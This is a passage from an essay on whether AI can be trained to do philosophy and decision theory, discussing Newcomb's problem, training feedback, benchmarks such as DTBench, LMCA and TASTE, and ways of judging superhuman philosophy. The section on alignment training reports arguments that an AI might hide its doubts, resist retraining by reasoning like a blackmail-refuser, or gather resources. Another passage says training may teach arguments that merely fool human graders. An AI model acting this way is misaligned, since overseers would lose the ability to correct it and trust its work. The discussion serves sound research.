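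Adelstein considers whether an AI might lack something that people need for philosophy. For example, a system that felt no pleasure or pain might be unable to see why pain is bad. He replies that such a system could learn people's judgements from their writing, and that if this were not enough, people could build conscious AI to do the philosophy. The problem seems less serious for decision theory, since Newcomb's problem doesn't obviously depend on what an experience feels like.

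He also raises the more troubling possibility that careful reasoning might only make an AI's beliefs consistent with one another. If the AI started with the wrong intuitions, its beliefs would end up consistent but wrong. This is what happens to the CDT agent who rewrites herself if CDT is mistaken.

### Philosophy as one science among others

*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (April 2026) gives a more direct argument, based on the views of the British philosopher in its title. Williamson thinks philosophy is a science, though, like mathematics and computer science, not a natural science such as particle physics. He thinks philosophy differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from each other, so theoretical physics might be closer to philosophy than to experimental physics. He also thinks philosophers make progress as other scientists do, through small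 contributions from thousands of researchers rather than through the occasional visionary.

If he is right, an AI that can use the methods of the sciences should also be able to use those of philosophy, because the two overlap so much. And if progress comes in small steps, developers could run many copies of the AI at once and give each a part of the problem. Someone who expects AI to automate the other sciences should then expect it to automate philosophy too.

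Williamson's standards for good work would also make training easier. According to *Must Do "Must Do Better" Better* (2025), he prefers precision to profundity and wants philosophers to build formal models with testable predictions where they can. Trainers could reward precision and successful predictions more easily than depth. But the paper treats his approach as one fruitful way among others to pursue philosophical questions, and training on his standards might neglect the others.

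Dai disagrees with the argument from Williamson's view, and the writer who set out that argument thinks Dai is more likely to be right. Dai replied that the formal accounts of mathematics and science are imperfect, but that philosophy has nothing remotely like them. He asked why people understand philosophy so much less well if it is just another science. He thinks people's better understanding of mathematics and science has helped them make faster progress in those subjects and improve AI at them.

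Williamson's defenders could answer that philosophy seems undeveloped because its successful parts become separate subjects, such as physics, which may once have been as confusing as decision theory is now. Even if they are right, the questions left in philosophy are the ones without a reliable method, and an AI would have to learn to answer those.

Another critic of the argument pointed out that an AI that decided 2 + 2 = 5 would soon fail at something, but no similar failure would correct an AI with a bad moral theory. Decision theory is somewhere in between. An agent who loses every negotiation has some evidence against her way of making decisions, but one who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and wins $1,000 gets no such evidence, because she expected that result.

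### What the training data leaves out

In June 2026, Dai discussed with Forethought, a research organisation, whether the wisdom of leading AI systems will inevitably lag dangerously behind their skill at coding, mathematics and science. One of his reasons for expecting a gap is that human writing is a poor record of how people do philosophy.

*Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* argues that an AI would have few examples from which to learn how to think of new arguments. Published philosophy consists mostly of finished arguments. A philosopher who presents a clever counterexample rarely describes the ones she tried first or what made her suspect that one existed. Her writing also doesn't show how her habits of thought changed.

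A related problem is that nobody can say exactly what the data should contain. Ruthenis argues in *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* that the lack of a workable definition is the main obstacle to automating philosophy and wisdom.

But much of this is also true of mathematics, since a published proof seldom records the failed attempts behind it. Developers partly got around this by having models reason at length and rewarding correct answers. A model could then learn ways of reasoning that worked, even if no text had described them. Gaps in the written record may therefore matter much less where trainers can check answers, which would make the lack of a check in philosophy more important than the lack of data.

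Carlsmith thinks developers could also collect better data. He is especially interested in examples of people doing philosophy "in practice", when they have to decide how a familiar concept applies to a new situation, because academic papers mostly contain broader theoretical arguments. He would also train related skills, such as the analytical reasoning of lawyers and the humility of good forecasters.

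Dai doubts that related skills are enough for philosophical competence. He has noticed that many cryptographers are highly intelligent and think very carefully, as their work demands, but are not particularly good at philosophy. He guesses that they lack good philosophical intuitions, though he does not know how to describe these more precisely. This is only one person's impression, and cryptographers may have had little interest or practice in philosophy. A language model, by contrast, has been trained on far more philosophy than any cryptographer has read.

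### Feedback with and without a checker

AI advanced very fast in mathematics in 2026, proving conjectures that had been open for decades. Mathematics is unusually well suited to training because a computer can check formal proofs. A system can attempt a problem thousands of times, and training can reinforce whatever led to the attempts that passed the check.

Suppose that only one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. A proof checker will find that one at little cost. Now suppose that the task is to write an original and sound argument about decision theory, and a philosopher has to judge the results. She approves 90% of the sound arguments and mistakenly approves 10% of the unsound ones. From 1,000 attempts, she should expect to approve:

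- Sound arguments: 1 × 0.9 = 0.9
- Unsound arguments: 999 × 0.1 = 99.9

Fewer than 1% of the arguments she approves are sound, so training on her approvals would mostly teach the system to write unsound arguments that convince her. If the system already reasoned well enough that half of its arguments were sound, 90% of those she approved would be sound. These figures are invented, but they show why human judgement may be good enough to train AI to do competent, ordinary philosophy but not to teach it to make rare discoveries.

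The philosopher would also need a long time to read 1,000 arguments. In his reply to Carlsmith, Dai lists slow and expensive feedback among the problems that developers may be unable to solve with existing or foreseeable methods. He adds that human evaluations do not seem safe once a superhuman AI is optimising its work to satisfy them. In the example, the philosopher's 10% error rate would rise as the system learned which mistakes she overlooked.

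Carlsmith agrees that philosophy may be unusually hard to evaluate, even compared with other subjects in which experiments are difficult. Trainers can't yet check a forecast about 2040, but they can grade older forecasts about 2025 and reward the methods that worked. Philosophy has no comparable set of older questions that events have since settled. Trainers could check which philosophical views became popular, but those views may still be wrong.

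*Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, which James Tillman wrote for Forethought in November 2026, suggests that the gap between subjects could widen as companies use more computation on each task. In training, a model might use at most 100,000 tokens, or pieces of text, to reason about a problem. Early reasoning models seem to have gained little from reasoning past their training limit. Tillman thinks that some recent models keep improving far past it, and that they probably do so most in subjects such as mathematics, where small steps forward are easy to recognise. A company could then get much better mathematics by letting a model think for longer, but the extra thinking might not improve what the model writes about philosophical questions such as Newcomb's problem.

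Tillman expects the benefit to spread to other subjects as AI systems learn to detect finer differences in quality. This gives some hope for philosophy, but only if the systems can learn to judge philosophical quality, which is part of philosophical competence.

The advances in mathematics show that AI can excel at a subject without doing experiments. This supports Adelstein's view that AI might make quick progress in philosophy because most of it requires no contact with the physical world. But the advances are weak evidence about whether the skill will transfer to philosophy, because someone who thinks training produces general reasoning ability would have expected success in mathematics, and so would someone who thinks AI excels only where answers can be checked.

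Decision theory should benefit more than most of philosophy, because some of its problems are mathematical. If people can state precisely what a theory requires, an AI might prove that two agents who follow it will always cooperate, or find a case in which they won't, and software could check the proof. The AI might also make progress on the unsolved problem of reasoning about what would follow if a function gave a different output. But no proof checker can determine whether a rational agent should maximise E(*V* | act = *a*) or E(*V* | do(act = *a*)), and an AI could do excellent mathematics with both formulas without having a good reason to choose either.

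### The comparison with badly drawn hands

In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (January 2024), Dai compared philosophy with drawing hands, a well-known weakness of AI image generators. The generators could produce impressive landscapes, but they often drew hands with four or six fingers, or with two thumbs. He took this as a warning that AI could be very good at most of a task and strangely bad at one part of it.

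People had proposed several explanations for the bad hands. A hand can take many poses, and other objects often hide part of it. In most training pictures, the hands were also too small and blurred to teach the system much. Users had found only partial remedies, such as running a second program to repair the hands afterwards. Dai thought that philosophy shared most of the causes of the problem but had none of the features that made hands fixable:

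| | Hands | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|
| Good examples are scarce in the training data | Yes | Yes |
| Much of the related data is unhelpful | Yes | Yes |
| The subject is a small part of the training data | Yes | Yes |
| People can quickly produce more good examples | Yes | No |
| People understand the principles involved | Yes | No |
| People can easily tell how well the AI is doing | Yes | No |

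A commenter questioned whether philosophy's problem was a scarcity of good examples. Philosophers could collect good examples if they exist and are merely hard to find, but there may be nothing suitable to collect if people have no clear idea of what makes philosophy good. Dai was unsure which was true.

Image generators later became much better at hands. This weakens Dai's comparison as a warning, because the weakness he chose was temporary, but it doesn't refute him, since he had said from the start that the problem was ultimately not very hard. The improvement would count against his view of philosophy if it came mainly from making the systems larger, since philosophical ability might then improve in the same way, but it would support him if it came from better training pictures of hands and from people's ability to spot mistakes. We can't tell which explanation is right from the improvement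 alone.

After the improvement, Dai tested whether leading models from early 2025 could count the fingers in an existing picture, which showed eight. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all counted ten, and ChatGPT 4o counted twelve. Developers have since replaced these models, and some models that interpret pictures do not draw them, so the test partly compared different systems. The result still suggests that AI can learn to produce something convincing before it learns to examine it accurately. An AI might similarly learn to write persuasive philosophy before it could tell whether an argument was sound.

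### Commercial incentives

Dai remarked in 2024 that more people were visibly working on how AI draws hands than on its philosophical reasoning. Companies had a reason to fix the hands, because their customers could see the mistakes. Customers also soon notice when software crashes, but few would notice a subtle mistake about decision theory, and some would prefer an AI that agreed with them.

A commenter on Dai's post expected people to notice if an AI was bad at philosophy and refuse to give it much power, just as nobody would employ an AI as a mathematician if it was bad at mathematics. The commenter also wondered why philosophy deserved special attention, since an AI might just as easily propose bad economic policies that looked good. Dai replied that people can probably recover from bad economic policies. He was more worried that AI systems would become very persuasive, and that people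 would not know how to defend themselves against bad philosophical arguments. The comparison with mathematicians also works only if employers can recognise bad work, which is much harder in philosophy.

Some of the incentives may be better than Dai suggests. Companies already train AI to clarify and criticise writing, because customers pay for it. One view, associated with Ludwig Wittgenstein, is that the proper job of philosophy is to clarify and criticise language. If that is right, AI might soon do philosophy as well as the best people. This would help less with decision theory, because an AI that acts on people's behalf needs a way to choose as well as a clearer description of the choice.

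Companies also have a more specific reason to care about decision theory. If their AI agents negotiate with other agents, customers will lose money whenever the companies' agents give in to threats or get into pointless conflicts. But a company would reward its agents for results it could measure. This might teach them to bargain well without teaching them what to do in new kinds of cases, or how to deal with agents so distant that nobody would ever observe the outcome.

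Philosophers could do some of the work without waiting for companies. In a *Metaphilosophy* article, Clay and Ontiveros argue that AI tools could affect philosophy as much as the invention of writing did. They expect the tools to increase philosophical progress significantly, and they think philosophers have an obligation to help develop them. Such tools could help people make progress on decision theory even if no AI became a reliable philosopher by itself.

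### Whether alignment training damages competence

Dai argues that alignment training could make an AI worse at philosophy. The argument starts from the fact that philosophers have not settled what values are or whether there are objective moral truths, so a competent reasoner should be uncertain about both.

Some possible answers to questions about morality and values imply that an AI should not always serve people. Objective moral truths, if they exist, may conflict with what people want. Or an agent's real values may be the ones it would reach after long reflection, in which case an AI cannot be sure that its real values match ours. So a philosophically competent AI could not be certain that it ought to serve humans. Training that rewards it for being certain also discourages the reasoning that would lead it to doubt.

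Under this pressure, an AI might hide its doubts, or it might become convinced that there are no moral truths, because this fits most easily with the belief that serving humans cannot be wrong. It might also say that it is uncertain about ethics but never apply this uncertainty to its own values. Dai sees a similar conflict in training an AI to accept correction, since people may correct it when they are wrong about something important and it is right.

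The argument is about ethics, and the damage might not affect an AI's reasoning about Newcomb's problem. But decision theory can also lead to conclusions that developers would dislike. An agent that follows functional decision theory refuses to pay blackmailers because its refusal makes blackmail less profitable. An AI that accepted this reasoning might resist its developers' threats to retrain it for the same reason. The developers would then have a reason to discourage the theory, even if it was correct.

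Forethought also discussed with Adelstein the related danger that selecting against moral answers people find weird could lock in something mediocre. The same could happen with decision theory. If a logical decision theory is right, trainers who penalised absurd-sounding answers would penalise the correct answer to the version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent.

One reply to Dai is that alignment does not require certainty. A doctor may be unsure about the philosophical basis of medical confidentiality and still reliably keep her patients' secrets. An AI might likewise be unsure whether it ought to serve people in every possible case, but conclude that it should accept their supervision while they cannot verify its judgement. Developers could reward it for behaving safely and let it express doubts. This seems the most promising reply, but it works only if the AI keeps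 its commitment after reaching its philosophical conclusions. Dai assumes that an AI's beliefs about philosophy can change its behaviour, and he thinks a competent AI might decide to gather resources and keep its own options open.

Another reply is to divide the work between systems. One AI could study philosophy without thinking of itself as an agent with interests, while others used its findings on behalf of people or just followed instructions. The person who suggested this was not sure it would remove the conflict. Developers would still have to train the philosophical AI, and they might penalise conclusions they found threatening.

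The AI researcher known as davidad takes nearly the opposite view from Dai. According to Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, he thinks that training a model to follow a constitution (a written set of principles) makes its reasoning wiser, and that rewards from automatic checkers corrupt it. If so, alignment training could improve an AI's philosophy while training in mathematics made it worse. But someone still has to write the principles and judge whether the model follows them, so this approach still needs good philosophical feedback.

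Dale and Saad suggest that if evolutionary debunking arguments make a system unaligned, the system is probably vulnerable to other failures as well. Even developers who value open-minded reasoning might therefore train a system to resist such arguments. That would be sensible if the arguments were bad, but it would make the system a worse philosopher if they were good. Developers would need to evaluate the arguments themselves to know which was the case.

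Developers could at least look for the kind of damage that Dai describes. Carlsmith recommends letting AI systems reflect on their own philosophical views, and perhaps modify themselves, under contained conditions. Developers could compare how a model handles equally difficult arguments before and after alignment training. If it became worse only at arguments that questioned its own obligations, that would be evidence that training had taught it to avoid certain conclusions.

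## What tests of current models show

Researchers have built several tests that might help developers check whether alignment training has damaged a model's ability to do philosophy. The best models now make very few mistakes about what each decision theory recommends, but they are much less reliable at judging arguments or plans.

### Applying a theory and favouring one

In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and colleagues released a set of multiple-choice questions about "Newcomb-like" problems, in which an agent's choice is evidence about what similar agents, such as copies of her, will do. The dataset, now called DTBench, has 537 questions, according to the research group Epoch AI. Of these, 407 test capability and have correct answers. The other 130 ask about attitudes, such as whether a model recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem, and do not count towards the score because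 they have no correct answers.

A capability question might change the amounts in Newcomb's problem and ask what EDT recommends. Suppose the opaque box holds $1,001, not $1,000,000, if the predictor expected the agent to take one box, and the predictor is right 99% of the time. An EDT agent's sums are:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,001 + 0.01 × $0 = $990.99
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $2,001 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $1,010.01

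EDT therefore recommends taking both. Someone who thinks EDT is badly mistaken has to give the same answer, because the question is only about what the theory implies.

*Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* describes an informal trial of this variant in early 2026, though the seven models were asked what they would choose themselves. All seven took one box in the original problem. With $1,001 at stake, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 switched to taking both, Qwen3-Max declined to answer, and the other four still took one. DeepSeek and Grok 4 both calculated values of about $990 and $1,010, but DeepSeek took both boxes and Grok took one.

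The post seems wrong to suggest that Grok was the more principled of the two. EDT and functional decision theory give the same values here, and they favor taking one box only if the predictor is right more than 99.95% of the time. CDT always recommends both boxes, so Grok's choice followed none of these theories. The question did not specify an accuracy, so a model that assumed a nearly perfect predictor could have stayed with one box consistently, but Grok's own figures were inconsistent with that assumption.

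More recent models seldom make such mistakes on DTBench. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the 407 capability questions correctly. Random guessing would get 40%. Oesterheld wrote most of the questions and Cooper checked every answer independently, so the remaining errors are probably the model's.

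Maya and Tom, the two rigorous reasoners who disagree about Newcomb's problem, would also get nearly full marks on the capability questions, because each can work out what the other's theory recommends. The questions cannot cover which theory is right, because experts disagree about that. A high score still matters, since a model that misunderstood the theories could hardly judge between them, but it is only a first requirement.

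### Whether better models favour better theories

*Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* reports that in the 2024 results, models that did better on the capability questions were more likely to take one box. So were models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, and on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers.

Models that are better at decision theory tend to favour one-boxing, but human specialists in the subject favour two-boxing much more often than other philosophers do. This weakens any argument for one-boxing based on the model results, because if skill at the subject led reliably to the correct answer, it should not lead models and philosophers in opposite directions.

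The post offers other explanations for the models' preference. People who write about decision theory online may lean towards one-boxing, and models learn from what they write. The people who rate models' answers may also find one-boxing more thoughtful or cooperative. More capable models may have absorbed these influences better. One-boxing may also be correct, and better reasoners may discover this, but a correlation between scores isn't enough to determine which explanation is right.

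Training might also push models towards CDT. Three of the dataset's creators worry that AI companies could do this without noticing. To see how, suppose a company has many copies of a model play the prisoner's dilemma against one another, with the payoffs used earlier, and reinforces whatever earns more than average. If a fraction *c* of the copies cooperate, the average winnings are:

- Cooperating: *c* × $1,000,000
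- Defecting: *c* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *c*) × $1,000 = *c* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Defecting earns $1,000 more whatever *c* is, so training reinforces it, even though every copy would do better if they all cooperated. A model trained this way might come to favour CDT without having seen any argument for it.

Attitude questions help predict what a model will do. In the early-2026 trial, the six models that answered also chose to smoke in a case where a gene causes both smoking and cancer, which closely resembles Nozick's story about the academic and the baseball player. One-boxing and smoking together fit both functional decision theory and the kind of EDT whose defenders say that a self-aware agent would learn nothing new from her choice. Neither answer shows whether the model had a good reason for it.

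### Judging philosophical arguments

A model that could choose well between decision theories would have to weigh the arguments for and against them. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, test part of this skill. They observe that people who disagree about a conclusion can often agree about an argument. For example, two people might both consider Nozick's baseball story an important objection to EDT even if only one of them thinks it succeeds.

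Each item in the dataset pairs a short text defending a position with a critique of it. The topics include decision theory, ethics, the philosophy of mind and AI safety. Experts rate each critique from 0 to 1 on several scales, such as how central the point it attacks is to the position and how well the attack succeeds, and then give an overall rating.

One text contains an argument that is supposed to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises, which many philosophers think is impossible. The premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is mistaken, because the premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes. Three experts gave this critique overall ratings of 0,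 0 and 0.05. A better critique is that the second premise is not purely factual, because if all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, then people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. The experts rated this critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, rated the mistaken critique 0.9. It repeated the confusion between saying that someone ought to do something and reporting that someone believes it. Cooper and colleagues describe this as a fairly typical failure, in which the model reaches a wrong conclusion without much reasoning.

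Models were scored on how they ranked pairs of critiques of the same position. A model that ranked a pair in the wrong order received a penalty equal to the difference between the experts' ratings of the two critiques. Across 856 pairs, random ratings had an average penalty of 0.173. The best model tested, GPT-5, averaged 0.080, a little under half as much.

Surprisingly, extended reasoning before answering did not reliably help:

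| Model | Average penalty without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 0.086 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 | 0.094 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.098 | 0.112 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.112 | 0.118 |

Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.02, so none of these differences means much. The researchers suspect that companies had trained models to reason using mainly mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check, and that the skill did not carry over. These results are more direct evidence of whether such training produces good philosophy than the advances in mathematics are. But the models tested date from 2025, and companies have since changed how they train models to reason.

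A more encouraging result is that newer and larger models, which are generally more capable, usually judged critiques better than older and smaller ones from the same company. The researchers had considered that safety training might make models worse at questioning widely accepted ideas, but any such effect was too small to reverse this pattern. Safety training could still have done some damage that the study didn't detect, because it compared finished models rather than the same model before and after safety training.

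### Agreement with the experts

The dataset has since grown and is now called LMCA. It contains 1,461 arguments and 2,140 expert ratings. According to Epoch AI, a model's score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Even an ideal judge would probably score only about 85, because the experts' ratings contain some noise.

LMCA makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which Cooper and colleagues introduced in August 2026. DTBench's capability questions make up another 20%. The rest comes from ACCoRD, which tests whether a model's answers are consistent with one another. For example, a model would be inconsistent if it put the probability that LDT is correct at 60%, but the probability that LDT is correct *and* most philosophers will eventually accept it at 70%. The second claim includes the first, so it can't be more probable. The index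 uses 567 consistency constraints that the researchers checked by hand.

Claude Opus 5 scored highest on the index, with 73.6 out of an estimated achievable maximum of 91. The two smaller tests together contribute at most 40 points, so its LMCA score must have been at least 56. The researchers roughly project that models will begin to approach the LMCA ceiling around August 2027.

That would not necessarily mean that models had become as good at philosophy as the experts. Cooper rated all but 16 of the arguments, so a model can do well largely by agreeing with her. Several people independently rated about 50 of the arguments, and they agreed with each other more than models agreed with people. This makes it less likely that the ratings merely reflect one person's taste. But people with similar training may make the same mistakes, and a model that avoided them would lose points.

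A model may also pick up clues unrelated to an argument's quality. Cooper and colleagues warn that the long critiques they wrote are almost always strong, while those written by models are disproportionately weak. A model could therefore score fairly well by recognising a style of writing.

Even without these problems, rating critiques is only part of what Dai means by philosophical competence, which also includes coming up with new arguments and improving one's own standards. Experts have rated several hundred model-written critiques, but the researchers selected many of them to be hard for other models to judge, so the ratings don't fairly measure how well models argue. Cooper and colleagues are working on a better measure, in which one model writes a new critique and another rates it using examples that experts have already rated, but it is not yet part of the index.

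Even a model that rated every known argument about Newcomb's problem as the experts do might still have no defensible way to combine those ratings into a choice of theory. Consistency would not settle the choice, since someone certain of CDT and someone certain of LDT could both satisfy every constraint in ACCoRD.

### Judging research proposals

Research planning raises a similar difficulty, because people have to decide which ideas are promising before knowing how they will turn out. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can predict which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher will prefer.

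In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety judged the proposals, with four researchers scoring each one from 1 to 5. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before these discussions, researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, hardly better than chance.

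To get clearer answers, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs for which one researcher reported strong confidence and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They treated that researcher's preference as the correct answer. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, which left 92 pairs from 50 proposals.

They estimate that other researchers would match these answers 77% of the time. Often no other researcher had rated both proposals in a pair, so they compared scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposal they scored with the person who set the answer. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where the same other researcher had scored both proposals. Both figures describe relatively clear cases, not research proposals in general.

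Each model gave the probability that each proposal would win, and the proposal with the higher probability counted as the model's choice. The researchers averaged the results over both orders of presentation, with and without the original question. Claude Fable 5 did best, with 60% accuracy. The other 18 models all scored close enough to 50% that they might have been guessing.

Fable 5 might have been guessing too. If each pair counts as one independent trial, the standard error of a guesser's score is

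√(0.5 × 0.5 / 92) ≈ 0.052,

or about 5 percentage points. A score of 60% is therefore only about 1.9 standard errors above chance. If 19 models all guessed independently, the best of them would reach 60% roughly two times in five. The models' answers are not really independent, which makes that figure approximate, and neither are the pairs, since the same proposal can appear in up to ten of them. On the other hand, 60% is well below the estimated 77% for people, so the test gives better evidence that models trail experts than that any model can do the task at all.

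The results show some signs of real ability. Fable 5 scored 48% when it used little reasoning and 60% when it used the most. It scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. In those 18 pairs, both proposals answered the same question, and models tended to favour the one that answered it more directly, even though their instructions told them not to focus on this. When the researchers hid the question, models' accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 percentage points, so part of the poor result may come from a specific habit that developers could correct. But 18 pairs are very few, and dividing a small test into parts tends to produce at least one part where a model did well.

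A reader commenting on the forum version of *TASTE* objected that neither side had a fair chance. People spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, while Fable 5 wrote little before answering and could not search the web. With more time, the experts might agree more, which would make the test more informative, or they might turn out to have different standards. Baig and colleagues attributed about a fifth of the disagreements they studied to researchers weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently.

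Baig and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on TASTE, although both were among the leading models on general tests of how well AI carries out tasks on its own. Opus 5 also had the highest score on the Conceptual Reasoning Index. But each model's TASTE score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the test cannot reliably rank the models.

TASTE is further from decision theory than LMCA is. Its proposals are for experiments, and researchers judge them partly by how well they expect particular techniques to work, so an excellent philosopher could judge them poorly. The test is relevant mainly because it measures judgement in another subject where nobody can quickly check the answer.

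Models did much better in a test that let them learn from results. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model designed experiments, received the results from a separate coding agent, and used them to plan the next ones. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much experimental computation as the best human attempt to reach the same score, although the advantage could be as small as 15%. The two tests differ in too many ways to prove that feedback made the difference, but the contrast is what we should expect if models are better at learning from results than at judging ideas in advance. That would be a problem for decision theory, where an AI could not run an experiment to find out that it favoured the wrong theory.

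## How to recognise philosophical skill greater than our own

Tests such as LMCA score a model by how closely its judgements match those of human experts, so a high score cannot show that the model has become better than the experts. People who plan to leave decision theory to an AI need a way to tell when that has happened. But philosophy has no answer key, and the people judging the AI may be worse at philosophy than it is.

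Philosophers usually judge an argument partly by who wrote it. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) quotes the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who points out that people have too little time and expertise to judge every argument purely on its merits. An argument deserves more serious attention if an expert wrote it or a demanding journal published it. Text from a language model comes with less of this evidence. One commenter on the piece used to assume that a difficult passage would make sense with enough effort, but could not assume this when Claude had written it. If an AI became much better at philosophy than we are, we might find its deepest passages as hard to follow as its most confused ones.

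### The ladder

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Adelstein describes an "escalating ladder" in which each generation of AI systems grades the next:

1. Human philosophers design tests of philosophical skill and grade a first generation of AI systems.
2. Developers adjust those systems to earn better grades, until they reason somewhat better than most human philosophers.
3. The improved systems grade a second generation, which developers adjust in the same way.
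4. The second generation grades a third, and so on.

The plan works only if a judge can recognise philosophy better than her own. Adelstein thinks people can, because it is easier to see that Derek Parfit, a leading moral philosopher, did very good work than to do work as good. A reader on Forethought's site replied that this was not at all obvious.

Expert grading is slow but feasible. The experts who rated critiques for Cooper and colleagues took an average of 5 to 15 minutes per critique when the text was short, so one expert could rate 1,000 critiques in roughly 80 to 250 hours. But the models' critiques tended to be weak, so the ratings provide little evidence about whether experts can grade work better than their own.

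Adelstein wants the graders to reward skill, not agreement with their own views. Suppose two AI systems write papers on Newcomb's problem, one arguing for taking one box and the other for taking both. Each paper defines its terms, answers the best objections and contains no mistake that the grader can find, so she gives both full marks. If each system then grades its own successors, we could end up with two superb philosophers who disagree, and we could not use their grades to decide which to believe. The grader could avoid this by marking down the paper whose conclusion she thinks is wrong, but then she would be rewarding agreement with her own view.

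Adelstein concedes that the ideal follower of Kant might be neither better nor worse at philosophy than the ideal utilitarian, who thinks people should do whatever produces the most well-being. He still expects that a sufficiently skilled philosopher would see the truth, just as a sufficiently competent biologist sees that the theory of evolution is true. He also allows graders to treat an absurd conclusion, such as that the Earth is flat, as a sign of bad reasoning, but this helps only when they already know the answer.

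Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed Adelstein for Forethought's podcast, doubts that recursive self-evaluation works as well as the ladder would need it to. One reason for doubt is that small errors could build up. If each generation had a 95% chance of passing on sound standards and nobody repaired any damage, the standards would have about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of surviving ten generations. The 95% figure is invented. A good philosopher might correct a flaw in the standards she learned, but she might also mistake a sound standard for a flawed one.

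Adelstein replies that in many fields people can recognise better work than they can produce, and that it would be a bit surprising if this abruptly stopped being true at some level of philosophical skill. But this ability could instead shrink a little with each generation, until the graders could no longer tell whether their successors had improved.

Some evidence about a single step comes from Cooper and colleagues, who had one model rate another's new critiques and found the ratings fairly accurate. But the rating model had expert ratings of similar critiques to guide it, which later generations would lack on questions beyond human ability. AI judges also did poorly on the research proposals in TASTE, so a developer would need to test their judgement in each subject before relying on it.

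### Shulman's contest on checkable questions

The researcher Carl Shulman has a plan that would give an AI a track record. Adelstein, who considers it arguably the most promising proposal, describes it in three steps:

1. Developers train several superintelligent AI systems with different "epistemic constitutions", or rules of reasoning. One might trust intuitions about particular cases, while another might prefer simple general principles.
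2. The systems compete on questions whose answers people can check, in subjects such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting.
3. People ask the winners the questions that nobody can check, and trust their answers.

In a 2024 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Shulman argued that AI could extend expert knowledge to subjects that people now treat as matters of judgement, including philosophy. He thought progress was possible because some people are already better than others at tasks such as forecasting. He also recognised that users would need ways to test the advice, since they would have reason to be suspicious if, for example, ChatGPT recommended a regulation that favoured its developer.

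The plan works only if the rules that do best on checkable questions also do best on the others. The contest would not help us choose between decision theories, for example. Suppose two AIs are identical except that one follows CDT and the other follows EDT. They will forecast elections and prove theorems equally well, because the theories differ only about what to do when a choice is evidence of something it does not cause. They will therefore tie in the contest, yet give opposite answers to Newcomb's problem. The organisers could add Newcomb's problem to the contest and score the AIs by their winnings, but a two-boxer would object that this assumes the one-boxer's standard of success.

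The contest could also favour a rule that does harm in philosophy. Adelstein suggests that reasoning about checkable questions might mostly mean finding simple theories that fit the data, whereas ethics might require starting with the right intuitions. An AI that won by treating awkward intuitions as noise might dismiss Nozick's baseball story in the same way. Adelstein answers that training a superintelligence might produce generally accurate intuitions, since it would presumably remove many human biases, such as our tendency to neglect the scale of a problem because we cannot picture it.

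He also argues that if this plan fails, it is hard to see how anyone could be assured of an AI's answers. A reader responded that besides extrapolating from checkable questions, people can ask whether an AI's rules of reasoning seem plausible in themselves. Adelstein agreed to add philosophical cases in which people are confident of the answer, but the reader thought this left open how to decide which answers are right. In decision theory, such cases would rule out an AI that told the student not to bother studying for his exam, but would not distinguish between CDT, EDT and LDT, because all three tell him to study.

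### Agreement among independent models

Adelstein suggests combining the views of several winners, hoping their mistakes will cancel out. He also proposes that developers build several ladders and trust the conclusions that the ladders converge on.

The arithmetic can be encouraging. Suppose that eleven models each have a 70% chance of choosing the right answer from two options, and that their errors are independent. The majority is right if at least six of them are, which has a probability of

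Σ (from *k* = 6 to 11) C(11, *k*) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3¹¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.92,

where C(11, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* models out of eleven. So the group is right about 92% of the time. But if all eleven models make identical errors, they always vote together, and the group is right only as often as any one of them. In an intermediate case, the models might share a single judgement on half the questions and judge independently on the rest:

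| Errors | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| Independent | 92% |
| Identical on half the questions | 81% |
| Identical on every question | 70% |

Voting also lowers accuracy if the models are usually wrong. If each model had a 40% chance of being right and their errors were independent, the majority would be right only about 25% of the time. Philosophy has no agreed answers to check against, so nobody can measure whether the models' accuracy on Newcomb's problem is closer to 70% or 40%.

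Very frequent agreement between models can be a sign that they share errors. Eleven independent models that were each right 70% of the time would all give the same answer to only about 2% of questions. If they were unanimous much more often, they would have to be more than 70% accurate or their errors would not be independent. In early 2026, all seven models in the informal trial described earlier took one box, but they had probably learned from much of the same writing about decision theory.

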